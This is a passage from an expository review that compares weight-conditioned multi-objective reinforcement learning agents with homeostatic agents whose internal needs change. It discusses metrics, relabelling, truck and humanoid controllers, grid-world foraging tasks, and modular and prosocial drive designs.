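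Minecart has seven policies to choose from, even though the cart's position varies continuously. When the weight on fuel use is high enough, the best policy is to collect nothing. The other six form three pairs. One pair favours the first ore, another favours the second, and the third collects whichever ore is quicker to get. Within each pair, the policy for the higher fuel weight accelerates less.

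The largest possible improvement from a new policy always lies either where lines cross or at an end of the range of weights. For example, if a program has found only the policies returning (10, 0) and (0, 10), their lines cross at w₁ = 0.5, where both score 5. The balanced policy would score 7 there, an improvement of 2, and its advantage falls to zero at 0.3 and 0.7. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) uses this fact to decide which weights a simulated truck should practise next.

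Some algorithms smooth out the jumps. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* explains that one of them, CAPQL, adds a bonus for entropy, or randomness in behaviour, so that returns change continuously with the weights. If an agent chooses once among the three policies and its reward is the score plus the entropy of that choice, the best probability for each policy is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The agent picks the policy returning (10, 0) 37% of the time when w₁ is 0.65, 50% at 0.70 and 62% at 0.75. Its behaviour now changes smoothly with the weights, but each setting of the weights still corresponds to one fixed rule of behaviour.

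A short menu of policies does not make an agent rigid, because each policy may respond to a vast number of situations. Having a finite number of policies also does not distinguish weights from needs, since a homeostatic forager has a finite number too if its body has a finite number of possible conditions. The difference is that the forager can switch between drinking and eating under a single policy as its deficits change, whereas a weight-conditioned agent keeps the same policy until somebody changes the weights.

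### Whether behaviour follows the weights

A trained network only approximates the ideal, and the field's usual scores don't show how closely. One such score, hypervolume, is the size of the region of returns that an agent's solutions match or beat, measured from a chosen reference point. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the three policies in the example cover an area of 70. An agent that ignores its weights and always gets a return of (7, 7) still covers 64.

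Expected utility can be even more misleading. The version that de las Heras Molins and colleagues criticize scores the best of the agent's solutions for each weight vector, whether or not the agent produces that solution when given those weights. If a network learned the weights backwards, returning (0, 10) when it should return (10, 0) and vice versa, its expected utility averaged over all weights would be a perfect 7.9, but its actual average score would be 3.7.

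De las Heras Molins and colleagues instead measure controllability separately for each kind of reward. They run the agent under many weight vectors and calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the weight on that reward and the return the agent gets from it:

ρ = cov(R(W), R(V)) / (σ(R(W)) × σ(R(V)))

W is the list of reward weights, V is the list of returns, R replaces each number with its rank in its list, and σ is the standard deviation. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return, −1 means that it always brings a lower one, and 0 means that the two are unrelated.

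The researchers used three games. In Tetris, agents earned rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, where 256 snakes share a grid, they earned rewards for eating food and the corpses of other snakes, and received a penalty for dying. In a battle arena with two teams of five, they earned rewards for gaining experience and destroying towers, and also received a penalty for dying.

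For each game, the researchers trained three kinds of agent: one on a single ordinary reward, one on varying weights without receiving them as input, and one on varying weights that it received as input. They trained each kind with 30 random seeds, kept the best runs and tested them with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. The table gives the hypervolume for each agent and the rank correlations for the agent that received the weights.

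| Game | Single reward | Varying weights, no input | Weight input | Rank correlations with weight input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 | lines 0.87, drops 0.73, rotations 0.70 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, deaths 0.96 |
| Battle arena | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | deaths 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

In two of the three games, an agent that couldn't respond to weights had both the highest hypervolume and the highest expected utility, although in Snake its lead in expected utility was only 1.99 to 1.97. It was simply a stronger player and collected more reward overall.

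The correlations differed by game. In Tetris, all three weights had the intended effect. In the battle arena, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, the agent avoided death better when the weight on death was higher, but it ate fewer corpses when the weight on corpses was higher.

It is worth checking whether an ideal agent could produce a negative correlation. Let t be the weight on one reward divided by the total of the others, and keep the others in fixed proportion. Write v for the return from that reward and u for the combined return from the rest. The best policy maximizes tv + u. If (v, u) is best at t and (v′, u′) is best at a higher value t′, then

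tv + u ≥ tv′ + u′ and t′v′ + u′ ≥ t′v + u

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (t′ − t)(v′ − v) ≥ 0, so an ideal agent's return from a reward cannot fall when the weight on it rises in this way. The correlation can still be below 1, because the other weights also varied in the test and because returns can tie. With 30 evenly spaced weights, the ideal agent in the three-policy example would have a correlation of 0.94. But the correlation shouldn't be clearly negative over evenly spread weights, so the −0.66 for corpses is a real failure.

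De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect that the design of the rewards is to blame. The reward is 0.01 for a corpse and −1 for a death, so even with weights of 0.9 on corpses and 0.05 on deaths, one death cancels out more than five corpses. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 may make this worse, because a high weight on corpses leaves little for avoiding death, and a snake that crashes early has less time to eat. An ideal agent would avoid death in order to keep eating, but a partly trained one might not. This explanation is conjecture, but it shows how a network can learn the wrong use for a weight. Mice, by contrast, ate in response to artificial hunger without any training.

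High controllability shows only that changing the weights changes the agent's behavior as intended. An ideal policy limited to three behaviors would pass the test, so rank correlation can't distinguish a flexible agent from one with a few well-designed settings.

### Changing one behaviour without disturbing others

Huang and colleagues also tested whether changing the weight for one style of behaviour in their simulated humanoids affected the other styles. They raised one style weight from 0.05 to 0.95 in 14 equal steps, lowered the other four in proportion, and recorded how all five styles changed. Responsiveness is the average slope of a style's reward against its own weight. Leakage is the average size of the slopes for the other four styles, and selectivity is responsiveness divided by leakage.

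With equal steps, the average slope depends only on the first and last points, so a style that improved steadily could have the same responsiveness as one that got worse before improving. To detect such reversals, Huang and colleagues also calculated rank accuracy, the share of pairs of test points in which the higher weight produced the higher reward. Random behaviour would give about 50%.

The main question was where the weights should enter the training calculation. The earliest option is to multiply the rewards by the weights, add them up and train one critic on the total. A later option is to train a critic for each reward and use the weights to combine the critics' estimates of how good each action is. The latest of the simple options also trains a critic for each reward, but applies the weights only after limiting how far each critic's estimates can change the policy.

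In the first of two simulators, combining early gave a responsiveness of 0.45, compared with about 0.23 for the later methods. It also gave nearly three times the hypervolume and performed much better on the fixed task of keeping course. But its leakage was 0.29, compared with about 0.11 for the later methods, so its selectivity was lower. In the second simulator, the later methods had the higher hypervolume, and responsiveness hardly differed. Combining later reduced leakage in both simulators, but no other result was consistent.

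Averages over the five styles also hid the fact that some weights barely worked. When the first simulator combined the separate judgements, rank accuracy for smoothness was 53%, close to chance. Combining them early raised it to 89%. Even then, the weight on energy use changed the other styles more than it changed energy use.

Some leakage is appropriate, because raising one weight lowers the other four, so the policy should give up some of their rewards. The styles are also physically linked, since a robot that swings its arms less may use less energy. A fairer measure would compare the observed side effects with those of the best policy for the same weights, but nobody can calculate that policy exactly for a walking humanoid. Hunger seems more selective in at least one respect, since artificial hunger in mice had no clear effect on the dopamine response to a tone that signaled water.

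### Losing part of the range during training

Hindsight relabelling, in which a training program changes the weights attached to old experience, can weaken a policy's response to its weights. Suppose a forager trains with weights of 0.2 for food and 0.8 for water, but finishes the episode with three meals and one drink. The program can relabel the stored steps with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which match the proportions of meals and drinks, and train on the relabelled steps.

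The technique comes from agents with goals, where it makes sense because a robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. But a hopping robot that shuffles forward and falls over has not shown the best balance of speed and energy for any weights.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated movement tasks. Relabelling clearly reduced performance in 19 of the 36 combinations, improved it in one and made no clear difference in the other 16. In the harmed combinations, agents scored below 90% of their score without relabelling for an average of 69% of weight vectors. In most of the cases examined closely, agents maintained their performance for weights similar to those they had achieved, but it dropped steeply for other weights.

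The networks had learned the relabelled weights well but lost the rest of the range. Inaccurate value estimates did not cause this, since in 34 of the 36 combinations the critic's errors were smaller for relabelled steps than for steps with their original weights. Blending one quarter achieved weights with three quarters original weights fixed most of the damage, cutting the abandoned share from 69% to 6%. In one hopping task, relabelling half of the steps did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them did severe harm.

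They also found a simpler fault in the usual formula, which replaces negative returns with zero before converting them into weights. Energy use is a cost, so its return is always negative, and relabelling always gives saving energy a weight of zero. On the four tasks with such a cost, at least 86% of the relabelled vectors were useless. They corrected the fault before measuring the effects above.

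Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2025) had earlier reached a more favourable conclusion in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They added relabelling to CAPQL and trained it on six movement tasks with five seeds each. Hypervolume rose in five tasks and expected utility in four. On the humanoid task, expected utility rose from 323 to 1,613. Hypervolume fell by about a third on a running-cheetah task, and the gains on two of the other tasks could have been due to chance.

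The results may be compatible. Shianifar and colleagues mixed the original steps with steps that had new weights, which made up 30% to 70% of the training mixture. Most of that range did little harm in the hopping task. Some of the new weights were random variations on the original ones, which would spread practice over neighbouring weights. But they trained for twice as long and used a different relabelling rule, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered. The later study found no benefit on the humanoid task with any of its four algorithms.

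Both studies show that an agent's response to a weight depends on practice with similar weights. The well-fed rats that kept pressing for food had a comparable gap in their experience, because they had never eaten that food while full. However, a wider variety of training weights may not always help. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Wang and colleagues report that language models that read the weights in their prompts became easier to steer when their training weights came from a narrower range.

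### Who sets the weights in practice

In applied systems, the weights usually reflect what an operator wants. Pathare and colleagues, some of them at the truck maker Volvo, trained a simulated truck to choose its speed, following distance and lane on a three-lane highway. Its rewards for safety, driver cost and energy cost are all in euros. With equal weights, the truck therefore aims for the best overall financial result, and doubling the weight on driver cost relative to the others has the same effect as doubling the driver's wages. An operator could use the weights to adapt one policy to countries with different wages and electricity prices.

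On an empty road, the calculated best constant speed is about 24 metres per second, and a three-kilometre trip at that speed costs €3.68 in total. The cheapest policies that completed every trip matched this cost per metre, with or without traffic. The truck's weights are more like the prices in Minecart than like hunger, because using electricity does not increase the weight on electricity.

A separate rule checks the gaps to nearby vehicles and blocks unsafe lane changes, whatever the weights are. Without this rule, fewer of the resulting policies drove without collisions. Pathare and colleagues left every policy that had a collision out of their frontiers, so the frontiers show only the usable settings, though an operator might choose others.

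*PCHC* lets the user of a humanoid robot choose between saving energy and withstanding pushes. The table shows how a simulated version of the robot performed when getting up from the floor. Success means it stayed standing after a strong push.

| Weight on energy | Weight on withstanding pushes | Average energy (joules) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
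| 0.50 | 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
| 0.00 | 1.00 | 666 | 97% |

The robot's behavior changes in the expected order as its weights change, but equal changes in the weights do not have equal effects. Moving from equal weights to 0.25 and 0.75 adds 16 percentage points of success, while the last step adds fewer than five. With equal weights, the robot used less energy and succeeded more often than a standard policy with fixed rewards, which needed 550 joules and succeeded 69% of the time. Policies trained separately for particular weights did about as well as the single policy at those weights. With all the weight on energy, a real robot rose with little effort but quickly lost its balance when someone pushed it.

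The network contains five smaller networks, called experts, at evenly spaced positions between the two aims. The weights given to the aims determine how much each expert contributes to the robot's movements, and intermediate settings blend neighbouring experts.

Designers tend to keep essential requirements out of the user's control. The humanoids in both studies have fixed rewards for their basic tasks, and the truck has its lane-change rule. The weights that users can set mostly control style and cost, whereas hunger and thirst serve an animal's survival.

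In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a teacher compares two short stretches of behaviour under a stated weight vector and reports which is better. The program infers a reward vector from many such comparisons and uses it to train a weight-conditioned policy. The rewards therefore come from the teacher's judgement, and neither they nor their weights depend on the agent's condition.

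### Weights the agent has not met

Testing an agent on new weights seems a good way to find out whether it has learned how its weights relate to its rewards, or only the right behaviour for the weights it was trained on. *One Model for All* (2026) describes such a test on a language model that receives weights for several qualities of its answers, and reports that the model accurately satisfied preferences that fell between those used in training.

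The test covers only interpolation between training weights, and the paper describes the result that way. The training weights included the extremes, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, every possible new vector lies between vectors used in training.

How demanding interpolation is depends on which policies the agent has already learned. In the three-policy example, an agent trained at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 has learned all three policies, so a new weight of 0.2 requires no new behaviour. If the agent has trained only at 0 and 1, the balanced policy was never the best one in training, so producing it at a new weight of 0.5 would be much stronger evidence of flexibility. A test with new weights is therefore informative only if the researchers know whether those weights require new behaviour.

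Pathare and colleagues also tested the truck agent on 500 evenly spaced weight vectors, far more than they used to guide training, with five episodes for each. In traffic, the usable policies formed a fairly continuous range of compromises. On an empty road, the middle of the range was missing. Slow policies all ran out of time before reaching the target, so their driver costs were nearly the same and only the most energy-efficient of them remained on the frontier. Changing the weights in small steps therefore doesn't make behaviour change gradually if the task offers no useful compromises.

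### A switch in the middle of a task

De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed an agent's weights halfway through a 1,000-step Tetris episode, which lasts about a minute. They first split the weight equally between clearing lines and dropping pieces quickly, then moved all of it to rotating pieces. The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, without any retraining.

The change took a short time to show in the rewards. The researchers attribute the delay to a recurrent layer in the network, which carries information from earlier steps. The delay slightly resembles how hunger in mice outlasts stimulation of the hunger neurons. But nobody designed the layer to sustain a motive, and the researchers show the delay in a single example without measuring how long it lasts under different conditions.

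*PCHC* made an equally abrupt change in a humanoid, from all weight on one aim to all weight on the other, and the robot carried on without falling. This is difficult because the policy has to continue from a posture the robot reached under the old weights, which it might never have reached under the new ones.

A quick switch alone is weak evidence of flexibility, since a network without memory cannot delay its response. The comparison with the rats that ran to the salt lever is also uneven, because the rats' need was new, while both policies had trained on weights from across the range. Huang and colleagues say they have not yet tested changing preferences or preferences outside the training range.

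### A new kind of reward

Suppose the forager has learned to find food and water, and its designer now wants it to value shelter. A standard weight-conditioned policy has no input for shelter, so the designer would have to add one and retrain the network to use it. The successor features of Barreto and colleagues would let an agent recombine what it has learned as soon as the designer introduced the new reward, if that reward were a weighted sum of features the agent already tracked.

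A closer match to the salt experiment would keep a sodium weight at zero throughout training, then raise it and record the agent's first choice. None of the experiments in this section does this. They vary all the weights during training, which is sensible for building a useful controller but leaves no weight that is new to the agent.

### A changed world

Flexibility also means pursuing the same aims when circumstances change. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in six simulated domains with eight algorithms, some of which train one weight-conditioned network while others train a population of policies. After every training episode, the program changed features of the environment, such as the friction of the floor or the layout of a maze. The researchers scored each agent by dividing its hypervolume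 in a test environment by that of the best known solutions there, so a perfect agent would score 1.

The best scores were 0.66 in a lunar landing task, 0.56 with a hopping robot, 0.41 with a humanoid, 0.37 in a maze with lava, 0.28 with a running cheetah and 0.07 in the video game Super Mario Bros. Teoh and colleagues also kept one Mario stage out of training. The agents scored close to zero on it, even though it looked like a combination of three stages they had practised, which suggests that they had memorized sequences of moves for particular stages.

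In one lava maze, the researchers compared an agent trained on many mazes with a specialist, giving both the same weights. The specialist followed efficient routes for each setting, while the general agent wandered and reached goals mostly by accident. The general agent couldn't navigate the maze well under any of the weights, so its difficulty had little to do with valuing the wrong things. The opposite case is a rat that knows where the water is but doesn't go to it because it isn't thirsty.

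Teoh and colleagues also found that having several weight settings helped. They used the hopping robot's usual fixed reward, which combines speed, effort and staying upright, to score both multi-objective agents and an agent trained on that reward alone. Several of the multi-objective agents did much better in all six test environments. The best weights on a normal floor favoured speed and made the robot lean forward, while the best on a slippery floor balanced speed with keeping the body high, which kept the robot upright. The single-reward agent had learned one style of movement for every floor and failed in the harder conditions.

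The researchers chose those weights by trying many settings in each environment and keeping the best result, though they gave the single-reward agent the same number of attempts. To adapt by itself, the robot would have had to detect the slippery floor and change its own weights.

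## Experiments on artificial agents that carry their own needs

A robot that valued its charging station more as its battery ran down would be changing its own weights. The idea is old. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) compares its simulated agents with robots that Walter had built by the early 1950s, which had to search for recharging stations. Most of the deep-learning versions date from 2019 to 2024 and run in small artificial worlds. Their agents do things that no fixed weight would produce, such as leaving a good place because they have had enough of it. It is less clear how much of this behavior depends on the agent changing its own weights, rather than on the weights changing at all.

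### Four rooms and four growing needs

Shuvaev and colleagues built one of the simplest agents of this kind for a task they call Four Demands. The agent moves about a grid of 36 squares divided into four rooms, which offer water, food, sleep and play. It has a need for each, which grows by one at every step until it reaches a cap. When the agent is in the matching room, it receives a reward equal to the current need, and the need drops to zero.

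The best strategy depends on the cap. The table gives the average reward per step for three strategies.

| Strategy | Rewards received | Average, high cap | Average, cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 0, 1, 0, 1 … | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alternate between two rooms | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | 1 | 1 |
| Tour all four rooms | 9, 0, 1, 9, 0, 1 … | 10/3 | 2/3 |

If an agent stays put, its need alternates between 0 and 1. If it moves back and forth between two rooms, each need has grown to 1 by the time it returns, so it collects 1 per step. A tour of four rooms takes twelve steps, three in each room. The agent returns to each room after nine steps away, when the need is 9, and collects 9, 0 and 1 over its three steps there. With a cap of 1, it collects only 1, 0 and 1. For caps between 1 and 9, the tour averages (cap + 1)/3 per step, so it collects more than moving between two rooms when the cap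 is above 2.

With fixed external weights, the best strategy would be to go to the room with the highest weight and stay there. Moving between rooms works better only because each visit satisfies a need that builds up again while the agent is away.

Shuvaev and colleagues trained 41 networks, each with a different cap between 1 and 100. The networks took the agent's position and its four needs as inputs. At low caps the networks learned to alternate, and at high caps they learned the tour. With caps between about 1.7 and 3, they alternated but spent an extra step in one of the rooms.

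Four Demands rewards an agent by multiplying need by intake, with no penalty for unmet needs. This can favour self-deprivation, since letting a need grow increases the reward for meeting it later. An agent that only alternates between food and water leaves its needs for sleep and play permanently at the cap. Four Demands therefore models appetite rather than the regulation of a body's needs.

In the abstract of the first version, from June 2019, Shuvaev and colleagues at first described motivation as "an externally controlled parameter" that stays constant within an episode. But in the same paper's Four Demands task, the agent's visits already reset its needs. The equations fit both descriptions, which may be why the mismatch was easy to overlook.

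### Removing the need signal

To find out what the need input contributed, Shuvaev and colleagues replaced it with zeros and trained another 41 networks. The needs still grew, reset and determined the reward, but the network no longer received them as input. Shuvaev and colleagues state in the revised preprint that the tour was the best strategy in three quarters of these runs. Only one network learned it, and most alternated between two rooms. In 13 runs, all with high caps, the network did worse than an agent moving at random, which eventually enters every room and collects a large reward when it does.

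The proposed explanation is that the needs help the network connect an action with a reward many steps later. A network that receives its need for water as an input can learn that the water room becomes more valuable as that need rises. Without this input, the reward for entering the same room varies for no visible reason. Alternation is easier to learn because the next reward is always 1.

Information about needs matters more for learning the tour than for following it. An agent can walk the loop using only its position, because the right move from each square can always be the same. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this reduced input was sufficient for the best strategies. An agent that visits the water room regularly may therefore be following a route rather than responding to thirst. Raising one need in the middle of a tour would distinguish the two, because only an agent that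 responds to its needs should ever change course.

The ablation also doesn't test the central comparison. It varies whether the network receives the need as an input, but the agent's own visits reset the need in both cases.

### A longer wait and a "smoking" room

Shuvaev and colleagues also trained a single network on caps from 1 to 10, with the cap as an extra input. The network switched strategy as soon as they changed the cap. This agent combines both kinds of control, because the experimenter sets the cap and the agent's own visits change its needs within that cap.

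They then tried a cap of 15, which the network had not encountered before. The agent toured the rooms as before but stayed two extra steps in one of them, for an average reward of 47/14, or 3.36, against 3.33 for the ordinary tour. This was a change in the right direction for a higher cap. With a cap of 10, the same pause would have lowered the average to 3.14, because the needs for the other three rooms would have stopped growing before the agent got back. But the gain is under 1%, it comes from one network, and a tour with five steps in every room would have averaged 3.4.

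Pausing increases the agent's reward because its other needs grow while it waits. The sum of its four needs, measured after each step, averages 15.3 during the ordinary tour and 17.7 during the slower one, which would be a loss for a homeostatic agent.

In another run, the researchers gave three rooms a cap of 1 and the fourth, the "smoking room", a cap of 10. In the version described in the preprint, the agent spent five steps in an ordinary room and then visited the smoking room once. Its rewards were 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 5, an average of 1.33. Alternating between the two rooms would have averaged 1.

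The agent stayed away longer when its discount factor was higher. With a factor of 0.5, it re-entered the smoking room immediately after leaving, since waiting for a larger need wasn't worth the delay. Shuvaev and colleagues compare this variation with how often different smokers crave a cigarette.

"Addiction" is a loose term for this behaviour, because nothing in the simulation makes smoking harmful and the agent does exactly what its rewards favour. Shuvaev and colleagues left out the gradual decline in craving after a smoker quits, and they note that modelling a drug that people crave more while enjoying it less would require another layer. In the run, a need that changes on its own produces visits at intervals, whereas a permanently high external weight would keep the agent in the smoking room.

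### One network for all needs, or one for each

When several needs compete, a designer can combine them into one reward or give each need its own learner. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They placed an agent in a grid with four resources that never ran out, each most plentiful in a different corner. The agent had an internal level for each resource, with a set point of 5. Each level started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step, and rose when the agent stood near the matching resource. The agent had to learn during a single episode of 30,000 steps.

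One version of the agent had a single network whose reward was the reduction in total drive. The other had four smaller networks, called modules, each rewarded for reducing the drive from one need. Each module scored every possible move, and the agent made the move with the highest total score. No one sets weights for the modules, but a module whose need is far from its set point has more reward at stake, so its scores differ more between moves and affect the choice more. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters and received the same inputs.

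The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The modular agent matched or beat the best single networks when its random moves fell to 1% after the first step. It also reached its set points sooner. Halfway through some runs, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady.

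Dulberg and colleagues suggest that a move that exploits what one module has learned also serves as exploration for the others. For example, when the hunger module outvotes the thirst module and the agent goes to the food, the thirst module learns what is in that corner.

The comparison is weakened by a difference in reward between the two versions. Dulberg and colleagues calculated drive with an exponent of 4 and a square root. For a single need this gives the squared deficit, so the four modules together work to reduce the sum of the squared deficits. The single network takes the root only after adding the fourth powers of all four deficits, so a large need reduces the reward for relieving a small one. If one deficit is 4 and another falls from 2 to 1, the module for the second need receives a reward of 3, but the single network receives only 0.46.

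Fixing one level at 20, which is 15 units from its set point, makes the difference extreme because the printed formula keeps that level in the single network's drive. Reducing another deficit from 2 to 1 then gives the network a reward of about 0.03, while the module receives 3. The single network may have lost control of its other needs because regulating them brought almost no reward. A single network rewarded for reducing the sum of squared deficits would be a fairer comparison.

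The modular agent's success also seems to conflict with the poor results that Abels and colleagues got from adding up separately learned best values. Each of those values assumes that the agent will pursue only one reward from then on. But Dulberg and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.5, which they chose because it suited the single network. A reward five steps away then counts for only 3% of its size, so a wrong assumption about the future does little damage. If later rewards counted for more, the modules might interfere with each other.

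*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same researchers, extended the comparison to a variety of environments. It reports that modular agents explored without being made to, coped with changes in their surroundings and kept regulating well as the number of needs grew. It attributes these results to efficient representation as well as exploration.

### Walking in order to eat

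In these grid worlds, the agent can already move and only has to choose where to go, whereas agents with simulated bodies must also learn to walk. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues argue that whole-body movement can emerge as a side effect of regulating internal states, because an agent that is short of food must reach food to recover.

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a four-legged agent with eight motorized joints and two internal nutrients, red and blue, each with a set point of zero. Ten red and ten blue food balls lay in a walled field. Eating one raised the matching nutrient by 0.1, which metabolism used up in about 33 simulated seconds. If either nutrient rose above 1 or fell below −1, the agent died and the episode ended.

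The main reward was 100 times the reduction in the sum of squared deviations. Eating a ball at a deficit of 0.5 therefore earned the agent 9 points, while eating one at the set point lost it 1 point. The agent learned to walk to food even though it received no reward for walking itself. The reward also included small penalties for tilting the body and for using force, so the movement was not purely a by-product of the main reward.

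A fixed reward for food can also teach an agent to forage, but not to stop. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* cites a finding by Yoshida's group that simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not lead to homeostatic behaviour. The finding shows that drive reduction differs from a constant external weight, but not whether it differs from one that varies.

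The nutrition study also examined whether such agents resemble animals over long periods. In one test of animals, biologists provide only one food with the wrong mixture of nutrients, so the animal must eat too much of one nutrient, too little of another, or both. Species resolve this conflict in different ways. The table applies three known patterns to an animal that needs 10 units each of red and blue but can get only a food that is 80% red.

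| Pattern | Red eaten | Blue eaten | Metabolism in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest distance | 11.8 | 2.9 | Each nutrient falls at a fixed rate |
| Equal distance | 16 | 4 | A surplus of one makes up for a shortage of the other |
| No interaction | 40 | 10 | Red never departs from its set point |

An animal with the closest-distance pattern eats until its squared error is as small as the food allows. With the equal-distance pattern, it eats until its excess of red equals its shortage of blue. With the no-interaction pattern, it eats until it has enough blue, however much red it also takes in.

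Yoshida and colleagues obtained all three patterns, which biologists have observed in locusts, by changing only the simulated metabolism. The reward formula and the learning algorithm stayed the same. After training, they turned learning off and tested each agent on about seven food mixtures, with 20 sessions of 8,000 steps per mixture.

The closest-distance agent overate when the food was mostly red. It had learned to go to blue balls when it was short of blue, but in the test both colours of ball contained the same, mostly red mixture, so it kept collecting blue balls while its surplus of red grew. The agent registered its shortage correctly but relied on outdated knowledge of what the balls contained.

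The researchers then added an external weight to the needs, weighting the blue part of the drive up to 16 times as heavily as the red part, and trained a new agent for each ratio. As the ratio rose, the agents tolerated larger errors in red, and their behaviour moved from closest distance towards no interaction. For the food in the table, a ratio of 16 to 1 implies eating 25 units of red and 6.25 of blue.

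These agents have two kinds of weight, a fixed factor set by the designer and the agent's current deficit of a nutrient. Their product determines how strongly the agent is drawn to that nutrient at any moment. When the fixed factors are 16 to 1, a shortage of red has to be sixteen times as large as a shortage of blue to have the same effect. A designer could make the fixed factor an input to the network, so that a user could adjust how strongly an agent responds to each need, but Yoshida and colleagues did not do this. They also left out any condition in which fewer than ten of the 20 agents survived, so their curves describe only the ratios and diets that an agent could live on.

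### Planning ahead and saving power

An agent with changing needs can also prepare for them, like a forager that drinks before crossing dry ground. In *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), simulated foragers minimized a combination of homeostatic errors and a penalty for moving. When resources were sparse, they planned ahead, for example by stocking up. In one-dimensional worlds, the researchers calculated the best behaviour directly, so stocking up follows from the objective and does not depend on the quirks of a trained network.

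Engineers have started to use internal needs in navigation. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) gives simulated vehicles a "motivational gate" that monitors battery level and mission time. As these move out of their preferred range, the gate adds a growing penalty that discourages wasteful behaviour. More economical behaviour then slows the drain and reduces the penalty.

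Shan and colleagues made the gate add a penalty rather than multiply the value of rewards, to keep the learning signal stable. A low battery makes this agent conserve energy but doesn't make a charger more attractive. Mission time is also an odd need, because no action can restore it. The architecture as a whole learned faster and navigated more safely than standard methods, but Shan and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to learned warning cues and to switching between two ways of learning, so their results provide little evidence about the gate's effect.

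### A need in another agent's body

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* separates receiving a need as input from being rewarded for reducing it, which usually go together. In its simplest experiment, one agent (the possessor) has food and another (the partner) has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and drops from high to low with a probability of 10% per step. The possessor can eat the food, which restores its own energy, or pass it, which restores the partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

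A possessor rewarded only for its own homeostasis hardly ever passed food. Adding the partner's energy state to its inputs made no difference. It passed food reliably only when the partner's drive also counted in its own:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

The possessor's behaviour follows from how much each action reduces the combined drive. In this experiment, drive is about 2.9 higher in a low energy state than in a high one. If only the partner is low, passing food reduces the combined drive by about 1.5, while eating reduces it by only about 0.3 on average, by removing the 10% risk that the possessor's own energy drops. If both are low, eating is better because it reduces the combined drive by 2.9, compared with 1.5 for passing. When a possessor with the combined drive could not see the partner's state, it passed food often and indiscriminately, but when it could, it passed food mainly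 when the partner was low.

In a larger version, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the other end. It could see only an outward expression of the partner's energy, not the energy level itself. To interpret that expression, it used a decoder trained on its own expressions and energy levels. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived, over 20 runs.

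| How the partner's decoded state was used | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| As an input only | 342 | 295 |
| In the drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Accurate information about the partner's need was almost useless to a possessor with no stake in it. Giving the possessor a stake lengthened survival several times over, even when the need was decoded badly. The researchers did not expect this and cannot fully explain it, and results with untrained decoders varied widely between runs.

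This means that an input reporting a need motivates the agent only if the reward also depends on that need, just as the reward depends on the weights when a weight-conditioned policy is trained. The experiment also shows that the regulated variable can be outside the agent. The possessor's actions change its partner's energy, which then affects the possessor's next reward, as its own energy does. However, the factor of 0.5 is an ordinary external weight that the designers chose and the agent can't change.

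### An agent's own weights against a recording of them

None of these studies compares a network trained on weights that its actions change with the same network trained on equally variable weights that its actions don't affect. The closest is a second task by Shuvaev and colleagues, in which an agent travels between ten cities connected by roads. Three of the cities start with a need of one, which drops to zero when the agent visits. The agent loses reward in proportion to the distance it travels, so it should find the shortest route through all three. It did so in 82% of tests, and its routes were on average 3% longer than the shortest route.

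The researchers then replaced the agent's true needs with estimates from a second network, the manager, which received the agent's location and updated the list of cities still to visit. Routes were still 3% too long with a manager trained on the correct answers, and 4% too long with one that learned only from whether the agent's rewards were positive or negative. It evidently matters little which network supplies the signal if the signal is accurate. But the signal still depended on the agent's behavior, because its visits changed the manager's estimates.

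A cleaner test would compare two agents with the same network in the same world. The first would forage with weights calculated from its own deficits, and the second would train on a step-by-step replay of those weights. Both would experience the same sequence of weights, but eating would not lower the second agent's food weight. Psychologists use a similar control when they give one animal whatever another animal's actions have earned. Comparing the first agent with one whose weights stay constant or jump at random would not separate the effect of controlling the weights from the effect of how they vary.

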